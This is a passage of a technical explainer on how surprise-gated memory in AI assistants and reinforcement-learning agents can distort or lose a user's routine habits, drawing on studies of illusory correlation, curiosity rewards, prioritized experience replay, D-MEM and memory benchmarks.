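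A running estimate can also become distorted, because people interpret ambiguous acts as confirming what they already think. A language model might do the same, reading an unclear request as support for the user profile it has already written. Counting only clear instructions would mostly avoid this, but keeping a general impression that the model rewrites after each session would not.

A running estimate also covers only what its designer chose to track. Suppose the assistant has counted how often its user checks drafts, and she later asks whether she is more careful with lawyers than with suppliers. The assistant would have to check the individual requests. It would also need them if it learned that a deputy had used her account throughout March, because a single total doesn't show which requests to remove.

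### Rare groups and rare acts

In 1976, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed that people may associate a rare kind of person with a rare kind of behaviour even if the two are unrelated, an effect called illusory correlation. *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* (Costello and Watts, 2019) gives the figures from the first experiment. People read 26 statements about members of a larger group (18 describing good behaviour and 8 bad) and 13 about members of a smaller group (9 good and 4 bad). Bad behaviour made up 31 per cent of the statements about each group, but people's later choices implied a rate of 34 per cent for the larger group and 44 per cent for the smaller.

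In a second experiment, good behaviour was rare, and people associated it with the smaller group, so a general tendency to think badly of minorities can't explain the effect. Hamilton and Gifford proposed that a rare act by a member of a small group is doubly distinctive, so it is easier to remember and seems more common than it was.

The main rival explanation is that people learn less about a group from 13 examples than from 26, so their estimate for the smaller group stays closer to 50 per cent. Whichever kind of behaviour is rare overall, good or bad, therefore seems more common in the smaller group. This explanation doesn't require people to remember rare events especially well. It also explains a later experiment with four groups, in which people saw only two statements about the smallest group, both good. They had no bad acts by that group to remember, but still estimated its rate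 of bad behaviour at 38 per cent.

Murphy, Schmeer and colleagues (2010), in *Making the illusory correlation effect appear and then disappear*, found that the effect faded as people learned more, which fits the rival explanation. McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton (1994) found illusory correlations when their instructions led people to judge from memory, but Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) also found them in predictions that people made as they went along. The effect appeared before people had seen which groups went with which acts. People may have reasoned that most people belonged to one group and most acts were good, so that group and good acts probably went together.

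Costello and Watts go further and argue that the inference is partly rational. If someone has seen k bad acts among n, and initially considered every rate equally likely, the best estimate of the group's underlying rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 9/28, or 32.1 per cent, for the larger group and 5/15, or 33.3 per cent, for the smaller. The smaller group's estimate is higher, as it is in people's answers, but by only about one percentage point rather than ten. Costello and Watts attribute the rest of the gap to random forgetting, which makes both samples smaller. Their simulation had to drop 80 per cent of the statements to get close to people's answers.

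The evidence that people remember rare combinations better is weak, but a surprise gate would favour such combinations by design. Suppose a memory system has the overall frequencies in Hamilton and Gifford's list and scores each statement by the surprisal of its combination of group and behaviour. A good act by the larger group scores 1.1 bits, a bad act by the smaller group scores 3.3, and the other two combinations score 2.1 and 2.3. With a threshold of 3 bits, the system would store only the smaller group's four bad acts. Similarly, an assistant could come to associate the clients a user deals with least often with sending without review, even if she waived her review at the same rate for every client.

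### When one act should count for more

Some rare acts deserve a lot of weight. In papers from 1987 and 1989, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued that people weigh an act by its diagnosticity, or how well it distinguishes one kind of person from another. One theft is strong evidence about someone's character because honest people very rarely steal, while an honest act is weak evidence because dishonest people also behave honestly most of the time. For ability, good performances tend to be more revealing than bad ones, since clever people make silly mistakes but it is hard to win a chess tournament without being good at chess.

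Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Each act multiplies the odds that someone is dishonest by

P(act | dishonest) / P(act | honest)

Suppose a dishonest employee steals at 5 per cent of opportunities and an honest one at 0.05 per cent. One theft then multiplies the odds that an employee is dishonest by 100. Each opportunity passed up multiplies them by 0.95/0.9995, or about 0.95, so it takes 91 of these to cancel out one theft. If one employee in a hundred is dishonest, a single theft, with no other evidence, raises the probability that the employee is dishonest from 1 to about 50 per cent. An observer is therefore right to give the theft much more weight than any one honest act.

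The honest acts still matter. If the same employee had passed up 970 other opportunities to steal, the evidence would overwhelmingly favour honesty under these assumptions, because a dishonest employee would have stolen about 49 times. This conclusion holds only if each occasion was a real test. If the employee knew a camera was watching each time, honest and dishonest people might have behaved alike, and an observer would learn almost nothing from those acts.

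Whether an exception deserves extra weight depends on the question. If the office assistant is estimating how often its user waives her review of emails, a single order to send at once should count as only one case in a thousand. One clear order is enough if the assistant only needs to determine whether she ever waives it. If she complains the first time the assistant includes a salary in an email, that complaint may be better evidence of her wishes than a year of emails without salaries, because those emails gave her no occasion to object.

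Surprisal is a poor guide to how diagnostic an act is, since a random reference number is equally improbable whether the person who typed it is honest or not. Bayesian surprise is a better guide. With the 1 per cent starting probability, the theft scores about 2.3 bits, but one honest act scores only about 0.00002 bits, so any practical threshold would discard it. The gate would also discard each of the next 90 honest acts, although together the 91 acts carry as much evidence as the theft.

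## What happens when reinforcement learning favours novel experience?

Favouring novel experience often makes a machine learn faster. But the machine can also keep favouring random events because it can't learn to predict them, and if it keeps only its surprising experiences, it can forget what it had already learned. Researchers have studied these problems since the early 1990s, and some of their remedies suit a user model better than others.

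In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward, such as points in a game. The agent need not contain a language model. Some agents seek surprise by choosing actions likely to produce something unexpected. Others use surprise to choose which past experiences to learn from again, which is closer to what a surprise-gated memory does. Noise causes trouble in both cases, but the effect is easier to see in an agent that seeks surprise.

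### Curiosity as a reward

An agent that scores only when it leaves a maze may wander through its whole training without a single reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a second reward, which the agent generates itself whenever it fails to predict what its action will lead to. The method works in four steps:

1. A network turns each game screen s into a short list of features, φ(s).
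2. An "inverse" model looks at the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on these guesses shapes the features.
3. A "forward" model takes the current features and the chosen action, and predicts the next features.
4. The agent receives a reward in proportion to the squared error of that prediction:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward. As the forward model improves in a familiar place, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on. With no other reward, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

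The inverse model is meant to filter out noise such as rustling leaves. Leaves don't help the model predict which action the agent took, so training doesn't push the features to represent them.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran agents in 54 environments with curiosity as their only reward. Using Pathak and colleagues' features, the agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. They learned to avoid dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because designers use new things to guide the player through the task. An office user's week isn't designed that way, so what is new in it may have little to do with what matters.

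### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for surprise fails when part of the environment is random. Even with a perfect model, the average surprisal of a random outcome equals its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Each press of a remote control that picks one of 32 channels at random gives the agent 5 bits of surprisal, however often it presses, while a familiar corridor gives it almost none. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

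The noisy-TV problem was a thought experiment until Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Agents that relied on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. Features learned with an inverse model couldn't filter out the television, probably because changing the channel was one of the agent's own actions.

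### Rewarding novelty or progress instead

A prediction can be wrong because the model has seen too few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model is too simple or lacks some information, or training failed to find the best solution. Only the first of these is a sign of new experience. Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more data would reduce it and *aleatoric* if no amount of data would.

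Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent a different prediction task, with no randomness in the answer. One network has random weights that never change, so it always turns the same screen into the same list of numbers. A second network is trained to predict those numbers, and its error becomes the agent's reward. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more like them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where rewards are very rare, their best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

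This method measures how new a screen is, but a television that shows a different picture every time keeps producing new screens. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports two other drawbacks: the method needs a well-chosen random network to begin with, and the reward fades as the trained network gets better at imitating the random one.

Learning progress is a different kind of reward, based on how much a prediction has improved. An agent watching static keeps making large errors, but they never get smaller, so it earns nothing. The idea dates from 1991, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do it with an extra network that estimates how large the error would have been before the latest round of learning:

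reward = expected error before the update − actual error after it

Both errors are on a logarithmic scale. Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward, like Bayesian surprise, is zero exactly when the model's beliefs have not changed.

They compared several methods on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and returned random readings. The figures show the average percentage of possible states that each agent visited:

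| What the agent's curiosity rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation error | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Pathak and colleagues' features were among the best without noise but the worst with it. Learning progress held up best, but its lead over disagreement is small compared with the variation across each method's five runs. Results also differ between tests. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), an agent that subtracted estimated noise from its prediction error was almost unaffected by a television in a grid of rooms, but the same method lost 60 per cent of its coverage in Hou and colleagues' test.

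Hou and colleagues still called exploration around noisy televisions an open problem in 2025. Telling uncertainty that learning can reduce from random noise usually takes a lot of data, so noise dominates the early stages of learning. The robot memory that Gorlo and colleagues described in 2026 still relies on its choice of features to filter out noise, as Pathak and colleagues' method did in 2017.

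### Replaying surprising experience

Many agents store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Each stored experience, or transition, records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the situation that followed. DQN, an agent for Atari games, keeps its latest million transitions, draws from them at random and trains on each about eight times.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made agents draw surprising transitions more often. They measured surprise by the temporal-difference error, δ. This is the gap between the value the agent had predicted for its action and a new estimate, made up of the reward it received and the value it now expects from what follows. The probability of drawing transition i is

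P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

The exponent α sets how strongly the agent favours large errors, and at α = 0 every transition is equally likely to be drawn. The small constant ε gives even a perfectly predicted transition some chance of being drawn again. New transitions start with the highest priority, so that a routine one doesn't go unused just because its error hasn't been measured yet.

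This changes the mix of experience the agent learns from, so Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by an importance weight, a form of inverse-probability weighting:

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

N is the number of stored transitions. The correction is complete at β = 1 and absent at β = 0.

Suppose the agent has stored 99 routine transitions with an error of 0.1 and one anomaly with an error of 5. With α = 1 and ε small enough to ignore, it draws the anomaly with probability 5 / (9.9 + 5), or about 34 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. Full correction gives the anomaly a weight of about 0.03 and each routine transition a weight of about 1.49. The agent draws the anomaly fifty times as often as any one routine transition, and giving it one fiftieth of the weight offsets this.

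Prioritizing can still help after full correction, because many small updates from the same transition let a neural network adjust gradually, whereas a single large update can disrupt it.

Adding the method to DQN improved the score in 41 of 49 Atari games and raised the median from 48 to 106 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. Adding it to Double DQN, a stronger agent, raised the median across 57 games from 111 to 128 per cent and made learning about twice as fast.

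Schaul and colleagues also tried prioritized training on handwritten digits, after removing 99 per cent of the training examples of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It made fewer mistakes than ordinary training on a test set with all ten digits in normal proportions. Over-representing the rare digits helped here because they were much more common in the test set than in the training set.

### Why agents often correct only part of the bias

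In their Atari experiments with Double DQN, Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1 by the end of training. They reasoned that a small bias matters little while the agent's behaviour and value estimates are still changing, and matters most when the estimates are about to settle. Full correction from the start slowed early learning on the games they examined, but lowered the risk of settling too soon and sometimes led to better final scores. The version that improved DQN in 41 games instead reduced α to zero during training and used no importance weights.

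The bias can be large for an agent that needs to estimate how often something happens. Suppose a replay buffer holds all 1,000 of the office user's requests, and the assistant learns one number, q, for her rate of immediate sends. Each check has an error of q and each immediate send an error of 1 − q, as in the Titans example. Ordinary replay with small steps settles at the true rate of 3 per cent.

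Uncorrected prioritized replay counts surprise twice, because a request with a large error is more likely to be drawn and also moves the estimate further. With α = 1 and up-to-date priorities, q settles where the two kinds of request pull equally hard:

0.97 × q² = 0.03 × (1 − q)²

This gives a q of about 15 per cent, five times the true rate, even though the buffer contains every routine request. With Schaul and colleagues' milder starting values for one version of the method (α = 0.6 and β = 0.4), the balance point is about 7 per cent. It falls to 3 per cent as β rises to 1.

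### Outliers and noisy rewards

If the anomaly in the example of 100 transitions had an error of 5,000 instead of 5, the agent would draw it 99.8 per cent of the time. Schaul and colleagues therefore tested a version that ranks transitions by error and sets each transition's priority to one divided by its rank. With α = 1, the top transition would then get about 19 per cent of the draws, whether its error was 5 or 5,000. To their surprise, the two versions performed similarly. They suspected this was because their agents already clipped every error to between −1 and 1, which removed the outliers.

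Clipping does not solve the problem of noise. Schaul and colleagues warned that the temporal-difference error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated five slot machines with the same average payout but different amounts of randomness. An agent that prioritized by error kept replaying the noisiest machine and neglected the steadiest one, so its estimates of the payouts improved more slowly and ended up less accurate. In a simple maze, an agent using the same rule concentrated replay on squares with random rewards instead of on the path to a larger, fixed reward, though it still learned faster than an agent that replayed at random.

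Carrasco-Davis and colleagues replace the error with an estimate of how much the agent could learn:

priority = ½ log(1 + E / A)

E is the epistemic uncertainty and A is the aleatoric uncertainty, both measured as variances. When E and A are both 1, the priority is 0.5 bits. If A is 100 and E is still 1, the priority falls to about 0.007 bits. The agent knows just as little about the average in both cases, but one observation would teach it much less in the second because the observations are noisier. On 57 Atari games, this rule achieved a higher median score than prioritizing by error, including when the agents differed only in how they set priorities. But it needed ten predictors to estimate the uncertainties, and each result was an average of only three runs.

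*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) describes a method that favours experiences the agent has trained on least often, as well as those its model of the environment predicts worst, so an experience can get priority without being surprising. The method helped Dreamer, an agent that learns such a model, adapt to changing environments.

### When surprise decides what to keep

Prioritized replay chooses among experiences the agent has already stored. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) tested surprise as a rule for deciding what to store, so it is the closest parallel to a surprise-gated memory. A simulated car learned to cross five kinds of road junction, one after another, with 10,000 training experiences for each. The car had a small buffer of recent experience and a long-term store with limited space.

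When the long-term store kept the experiences with the largest errors, the car forgot how to handle earlier junctions. When it kept a random sample of everything so far, the car remembered how to handle those junctions and did nearly as well as one with unlimited storage. Isele and Cosgun explain that surprising experiences represent what the agent hasn't learned, so storing them does little to preserve what it has learned. Keeping only the least surprising experiences didn't work well either, which suggests that the store needs to be representative of all the car's experience.

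Selecting experiences by surprise did better in another of the paper's tests, in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. When the car had 2,000 experiences of one junction and then 25,000 of another, a store that covered different situations evenly preserved its skill at the first junction better than a random sample did. A random sample keeps experiences in proportion to how often they occur, so it can keep too few from a rare but important task.

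Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, report better results from using surprise to choose which examples to replay. They trained the language model T5 on a series of text-classification tasks and stored 2 per cent of the examples for replay. On a long series of tasks, final accuracy was 72.1 per cent when they stored the examples with the highest average surprisal and 69.1 per cent when they chose examples at random. On a series of only four tasks, it was 77.2 per cent with surprisal and 76.9 per cent with random choice.

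Surprise may account for only a small part of that three-point gain. Hazard and colleagues gave every task an equal share of the store when they selected by surprise, but the random sample had no quotas. In a separate comparison with 500 stored examples, they added equal numbers from each task after training on it. Random selection scored 72.4 per cent and selection by surprise 73.1. With only 150 examples, random selection was slightly ahead. Selection by surprise had a clearer advantage when the model replayed fewer old examples for each new one.

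The quotas kept examples from every task in the store, but not every kind of example. When Hazard and colleagues measured surprise only on the answer, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, accuracy on the long series dropped to 61.2 per cent. They think the store filled with the most surprising answers, while other answers may never have entered it. An office assistant could have the same problem if it reserved space for email but kept only the instructions to send a message immediately.

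### From replay buffers to a user's habits

The noisy-TV problem applies directly to user models, because surprise-driven memory stores unpredictable behaviour even when it is uninformative. Suppose a user picks her lunch at random from a menu of 32 dishes and asks the assistant to order it. Each request carries 5 bits of surprisal, almost as much as an instruction to send a message immediately. A gate based on surprisal would fill the memory with lunch orders, although after a few weeks the assistant would learn almost nothing new about her from another one.

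Not all of these remedies would work as well for an assistant. Pathak and colleagues' features keep the information that helps a model work out the agent's own actions. For a robot, that filters out blowing leaves, but most of what a user does is not a response to her assistant, so this kind of filter could discard much of what the assistant needs to learn. Measuring learning progress would work better for the lunches, since the assistant's predictions about them would soon stop improving.

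The biggest difference is that prioritized replay keeps the data needed for correction. A routine transition stays in the buffer until newer experience pushes it out, so the agent can still draw it, and importance weights can restore its influence. If a gate never stored the 970 requests to check a draft, the agent has nothing to reweight. When Schaul and colleagues considered using priorities to decide what to delete, they wrote, "Erasing is a more final decision than reducing the replay probability", and suggested that it might call for more emphasis on diversity.

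A gated store can work well if another part of the system keeps track of ordinary conditions. Gorlo and colleagues' robot stored only 1.7 per cent of its video frames as episodes, but also kept a continuously updated map of its surroundings. It answered 79.6 per cent of a set of questions correctly, compared with 71.1 per cent with the map alone. It scored 76.1 per cent when it saved the same number of episodes at regular or random moments. Those evenly spread episodes helped with questions about the recording as a whole, such as whether the weather was sunny.

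## What do tests show is lost when routine exchanges are skipped?

Tests suggest that a memory that skips routine exchanges loses some ordinary facts, though probably fewer than the main study's published figures imply. The tests show much less about habits, because the standard benchmarks rarely include questions about them.

### How D-MEM scores a message

Song and Xin (2026), in *D-MEM*, tried to cut the cost of A-MEM, a memory that turns every message into a note, links it to related notes and has a language model revise the older ones. In A-MEM, even a "thanks" sets off the whole process. D-MEM first scores each message:

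score = min(1, [utility ≥ τ] × utility × (surprise + 0.4))

The square bracket equals 1 if the message's utility reaches a cut-off, τ, and 0 otherwise. A language model rates utility by sorting messages into three classes. Transient messages, such as small talk, get a utility of 0. The other two classes, messages that matter for days or weeks and messages that matter for months or longer, get a value up to 1.

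Surprise here is a form of novelty by dissimilarity. The system finds the stored memory most similar to the message, then compares that similarity, s, with the average μ and standard deviation d of recent ones:

surprise = 1 / (1 + e^((s − μ)/d))

The system skips any message that scores below 0.3. From 0.3 up to 0.7, it writes a note but doesn't link it or revise older ones. At 0.7 or above, it runs the full process.

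The system scores a message by adding 0.4 to its surprise and multiplying the result by its utility. A message with a utility of 0.5 that closely resembles something in memory might have a surprise of 0.1. It scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the system skips it. Another message with the same utility but a surprise of 0.9 scores 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, so the system writes a note. The added 0.4 protects useful messages that the system expected. A message with a utility of 0.8 and a surprise of zero still scores 0.32 and gets a note.

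Song and Xin call the score a reward prediction error, after the brain's dopamine signal for the difference between expected and actual reward. But the score's formula includes no reward and no explicit prediction.

D-MEM measures surprise relative to recent messages, so it may discard fewer habits than a system with a fixed threshold. A surprise of 0.1 requires a similarity about 2.2 standard deviations above the recent average. If the office user spent a morning asking to check drafts, high similarity would become the average, and her next request would have a surprise of about 0.5. With a utility of 0.5, D-MEM would score the request 0.45 and make a note of it. Whether D-MEM recorded her habit would then depend mainly on whether the language model rated "show me the draft first" as more than transient.

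### What D-MEM skipped

Song and Xin tested D-MEM on LoCoMo, a set of long dialogues that Nemori's developers also used, and on their own noisier version, LoCoMo-Noise. To make it, they had GPT-4o-mini write extra turns and inserted them at random places. Of these turns, 40 per cent were filler such as "Yeah doing well!", 30 per cent were passing updates such as "brb getting coffee", and 30 per cent were abrupt changes of subject. They say noise makes up 75 per cent of all turns, but they also define it as 75 added turns for every 100 original ones, which would make it 43 per cent of all turns.

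D-MEM's gate skipped a larger share of the real dialogue turns (53.9 per cent) than of the noise (43.2 per cent). Song and Xin explain that some of the noise was plausible enough to seem relevant, while many real turns were small talk. But the gate also skipped real turns that mentioned details such as someone's job or a one-time event.

The skipping was traced to the utility rating. Every skipped turn had a utility below 0.3, regardless of its surprise, so the result is evidence about gating in general, not surprise in particular. It is still relevant to how an agent learns a user's habits, because the language model rated each message separately, and a single request to see a draft has little lasting value.

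Song and Xin suggest lowering the skip threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to recover more of the real turns. This may not help much, because the formula gives a score of zero to any message below the utility cut-off, so those messages would still be skipped. To recover them, a designer would have to lower the cut-off itself.

D-MEM doesn't delete skipped turns immediately. It keeps their original text in a "shadow buffer", a queue that drops its oldest entries first. If a search of the main memory returns only weak matches, the system also gives the language model the buffer. This works for a question such as "Did I just mention the weather?" but might not work for one about how the office user likes her messages sent. The main memory could hold several notes about sending messages right away. These would match the question well, so the system wouldn't use the buffer, which would contain her recent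 requests to check.

### A trade-off that looks like a labelling error

Song and Xin tested accuracy on the clean dialogues using F1, which here scores the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer from 0 to 100. D-MEM scored lower than A-MEM on questions that need a single fact (21.6 against 44.7) but higher on questions that need several (42.7 against 27.0). They conclude that skipping routine turns loses simple facts but leaves a cleaner memory for complex reasoning.

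However, D-MEM's two labels are almost certainly swapped. LoCoMo's data file identifies question types by number, and *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) points out that the numbers don't follow the order in which the LoCoMo paper describes the types. Going by that order, Type 1 would be the single-fact questions, but it is the several-fact ones.

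The scores support the idea that the single-fact and several-fact labels were swapped. *H-Mem+* (2026) counts 841 single-fact and 282 several-fact questions among LoCoMo's 1,986. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, D-MEM's scores average about 32 with the printed labels and about 38 with the two labels swapped. The paper gives an overall score of 37.4, which is closer to the second average. If the printed labels were correct, adding noise would also have raised A-MEM's score on several-fact questions from 27.0 to 36.5, which would be odd.

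With the labels corrected, the results are:

| Question type | A-MEM, clean | D-MEM, clean | A-MEM, noisy | D-MEM, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 44.7 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 41.2 |
| Several facts | 27.0 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 24.6 |
| Time | 45.9 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 44.0 |
| Outside knowledge | 12.1 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| No answer in the dialogue | 50.0 | 43.1 | 38.8 | 41.2 |

The trade-off between simple and complex questions disappears. D-MEM does slightly worse than A-MEM on every type of question when the dialogue is clean, and better on most types when it is noisy. This is roughly what one would expect from a filter that discards some useful material. *CraniMem* describes a memory gated by goals and usefulness, and also reports that noise reduced its performance less than that of two ungated systems.

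The paper reports a small overall lead for D-MEM on clean dialogues, 37.4 against A-MEM's 35.9. But A-MEM's total came from a different source than its scores by question type, which average about 42 when weighted the same way. The differences are also uncertain because Song and Xin used 199 questions, the number *H-Mem+* gives for just one of LoCoMo's ten conversations.

### Where the savings came from

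On the noisy dialogues, D-MEM used 319,000 tokens and A-MEM used 1,648,000, a saving of about 80 per cent. Song and Xin also tested earlier versions of their gate:

| System | Turns skipped | Overall F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | None | 33.6 | 1,648,000 |
| Utility and surprise added together | 9.6% | 33.4 | 489,000 |
| Multiplied, with 0.1 added to surprise | 68.5% | 29.1 | 497,000 |
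| Multiplied, with 0.4 added to surprise | 41.1% | 32.4 | 531,000 |
| The same, plus keyword search and the buffer | 41.1% | 36.9 | 319,000 |

(The 41.1 per cent can't be an average of the 53.9 and 43.2 per cent reported for real and noisy turns, so those figures may come from a different run.)

The version that skipped fewer than one turn in ten already cut the token count by 70 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the saving therefore came from processing messages with fewer tokens rather than from skipping them. An agent could write a brief note about nearly every routine request and still avoid most of A-MEM's token use.

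The gate doesn't explain D-MEM's higher accuracy either. With the gate alone, D-MEM scored 32.4, slightly below A-MEM. It passed A-MEM only after Song and Xin added keyword search and the buffer, and they didn't report results for A-MEM with keyword search.

The study's closest test of dropping expected messages is the version that added only 0.1 to a message's surprise score. In that version, a message with a utility of 0.4 and an average surprise of 0.5 scores 0.24, so the system skips it. With 0.4 added instead, the message scores 0.36 and gets a note. The 0.1 version had the lowest overall F1, and it scored 33.8 on questions about time, compared with 45.5 for the 0.4 version. The two versions also extracted names from messages differently, so the smaller constant may not account for the whole gap.

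### Surprise against other ways of choosing

The robot memory of Gorlo and colleagues offers better evidence about surprise itself, because they compared it with other selection rules that had the same memory budget. Their system uses a video model to turn the latest 64 frames into a list of 1,024 numbers, z. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for each number over the last 64 lists, and measures how far the new list departs from them:

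surprise = average over all the numbers of |z − μ| / σ

When this score peaks above a threshold, the robot stores a clip of eight frames. The threshold is roughly one standard deviation above the median, calculated so that a few extreme scores can't distort it. The robot stored about 1.3 clips a minute, or around thirty per recording.

Gorlo and colleagues then asked questions about seven recordings that a robot had made outside the laboratory, with the robot's map always available.

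| Clips stored | Correct answers | Error in place | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
| At regular intervals | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.94 min |
| At random moments | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 1.97 min |
| At surprising moments | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.51 min |

Regular and random clips helped with general questions, such as the one about sunny weather. But the robot estimated when things happened less accurately with these clips than with none, apparently because redundant images led the language model that answered the questions to make mistakes.

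The advantage of storing surprising events depends partly on what people ask. One question was about the colour of the hat worn by a person who had opened a door for the robot. Gorlo and colleagues argue that people tend to refer to surprising events when they talk about the past, so a memory of surprises suits their questions. Such a memory would be less suited to a question about how often people held doors open, which requires a count. Even the weather question doesn't test counting, because a single outdoor clip can answer it.

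Unlike a gate that learns, this one can keep recording an event that has happened many times before. Its predictions cover only a short stretch of recent video, so a striking person who walks past every morning can trigger a new clip each time. Gorlo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that the system should respond less to repeated sights. For an office assistant, however, those repeated clips could be the only evidence of a routine.

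The surprise score was also used to divide videos into events. On everyday clips, it matched human judgements better than any other method tested, with an average F1 of 0.833 against 0.817 for the next best. On Olympic sports it scored only 0.423, while the best other method that processed video as it arrived scored 0.547. Dividing sports videos correctly depends on knowing the sport, for example to tell where a triple jumper's run ends and the jump begins. A user's working routine may have similar divisions that matter to her but cause no abrupt change in the data.

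### What the standard benchmarks ask

A test doesn't penalize a memory system for losing a user's habit if no question depends on that habit. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, the 2024 paper that introduced the LoCoMo benchmark, describes dialogues that language models generated from invented personalities and timelines of events. The two speakers tell each other about their lives. Neither is a user who makes the same request of an assistant every day, so the dialogues contain few of the routine exchanges this section is about.

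LoCoMo's questions are mostly about particular facts. EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark, *LoCoMo*, gives the example "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?" *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 77 per cent of the 321 questions about time begin with "when", and 65 per cent of another group of 282 begin with "what". The answers are also not fully reliable. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs found 99 errors, which affected 6.4 per cent of the answer key.

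Some LongMemEval questions look closer to tests of frequency. Vectorize, which publishes results for a memory system called Hindsight, gives the example "How many tops have I bought from H&M so far?" The user first mentions buying three and later gives the total as five, so the system has to find the latest total. Another example asks how many days the user spent on breaks from social media. The answer is 17, the sum of a 7-day break and a 10-day break. A surprise-gated memory could do well on both questions, because the first doesn't require counting purchases and a break from social media is the kind of event it would keep.

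Zhang and colleagues compared 16 benchmarks when they introduced their own, HABIT-Bench. They judged that neither LoCoMo nor LongMemEval tests whether a system can recognise an exception or infer something from weak evidence spread over many sessions. Six of the others, all from 2026, fully test the use of weak evidence.

### Benchmarks that ask about habits

*LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing memory for how often things happen. It simulates a year in the lives of ten people, with about 14 events a day, and the memory system has to piece each life together from messages, calendars, photos and health records. Some questions require a count, such as how many times the user met colleagues from marketing in one quarter. Others are about the user's usual routine at the gym. Of the 2,003 questions, 429 concern habits, skills, emotions or preferences.

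MemOS, the best of three memory systems, answered 55.2 per cent of all the questions correctly. Hindsight answered 41.0 per cent, although it had scored around 90 per cent on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which test recall of facts from dialogue. Doing well on those tests evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on this one. But the scattered sources also make this test harder, so the gap doesn't measure how badly systems learn habits.

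*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference partly by repetition. It uses 200 user histories built from more than a million real social media interactions. An explicit action that supports a preference, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering over a post, counts for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points of explicit evidence or 50 points of implicit evidence, which takes a hundred implicit signals. The paper treats isolated contradictions as noise. A memory that stopped recording what a user lingered over once that became predictable couldn't apply the 50-point threshold unless it kept a separate count.

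HABIT-Bench involves less repetition but more interpretation. For instance, ten sessions contain evidence of a stable cooking habit, but only three of them are plain repeats. The rest include an exception and a suggestion that the user rejected. Given only the relevant sessions, the language model Qwen3-235B chose the right action between 39 and 58 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. When Zhang and colleagues told it the habit and the action it required, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time. The difficulty lay mostly in working out from the sessions what the habit was and whether it applied.

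A preference that appears only once is also harder to infer than to recall. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) has two conversations for each of 1,000 preferences, one in which the user states the preference and another in which it must be inferred from behaviour. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, reading the full history, later reported 99.3 per cent of the stated preferences and 80.4 per cent of the inferred ones. A-MEM, which ran on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, reported 89.8 and 20.1 per cent.

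An agent can remember a habit and still fail to recognise when it applies. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems on the same habits in two ways. When the question named the habit and asked for the missing details, the systems scored between 52 and 57 per cent. When it described only a situation, such as a Sunday at 9:15 with coffee just poured, the systems had to infer that this was when the user reviewed her weekly budget, and they scored between 5 and 10 per cent. They scored between 62 and 66 per cent on preferences tested in the same way.

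LifeBench, HABIT-Bench and DynamicMem report no results for a surprise-gated memory system, and the D-MEM and Nemori papers tested recall of facts. How much of a habit such a gate would lose can therefore still only be inferred from how the gate works. Zhong and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they switched off reinforcement in PreCoMem, but none of their questions was about how often a user did something.

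## How does one unusual request become a false belief about what a user wants?

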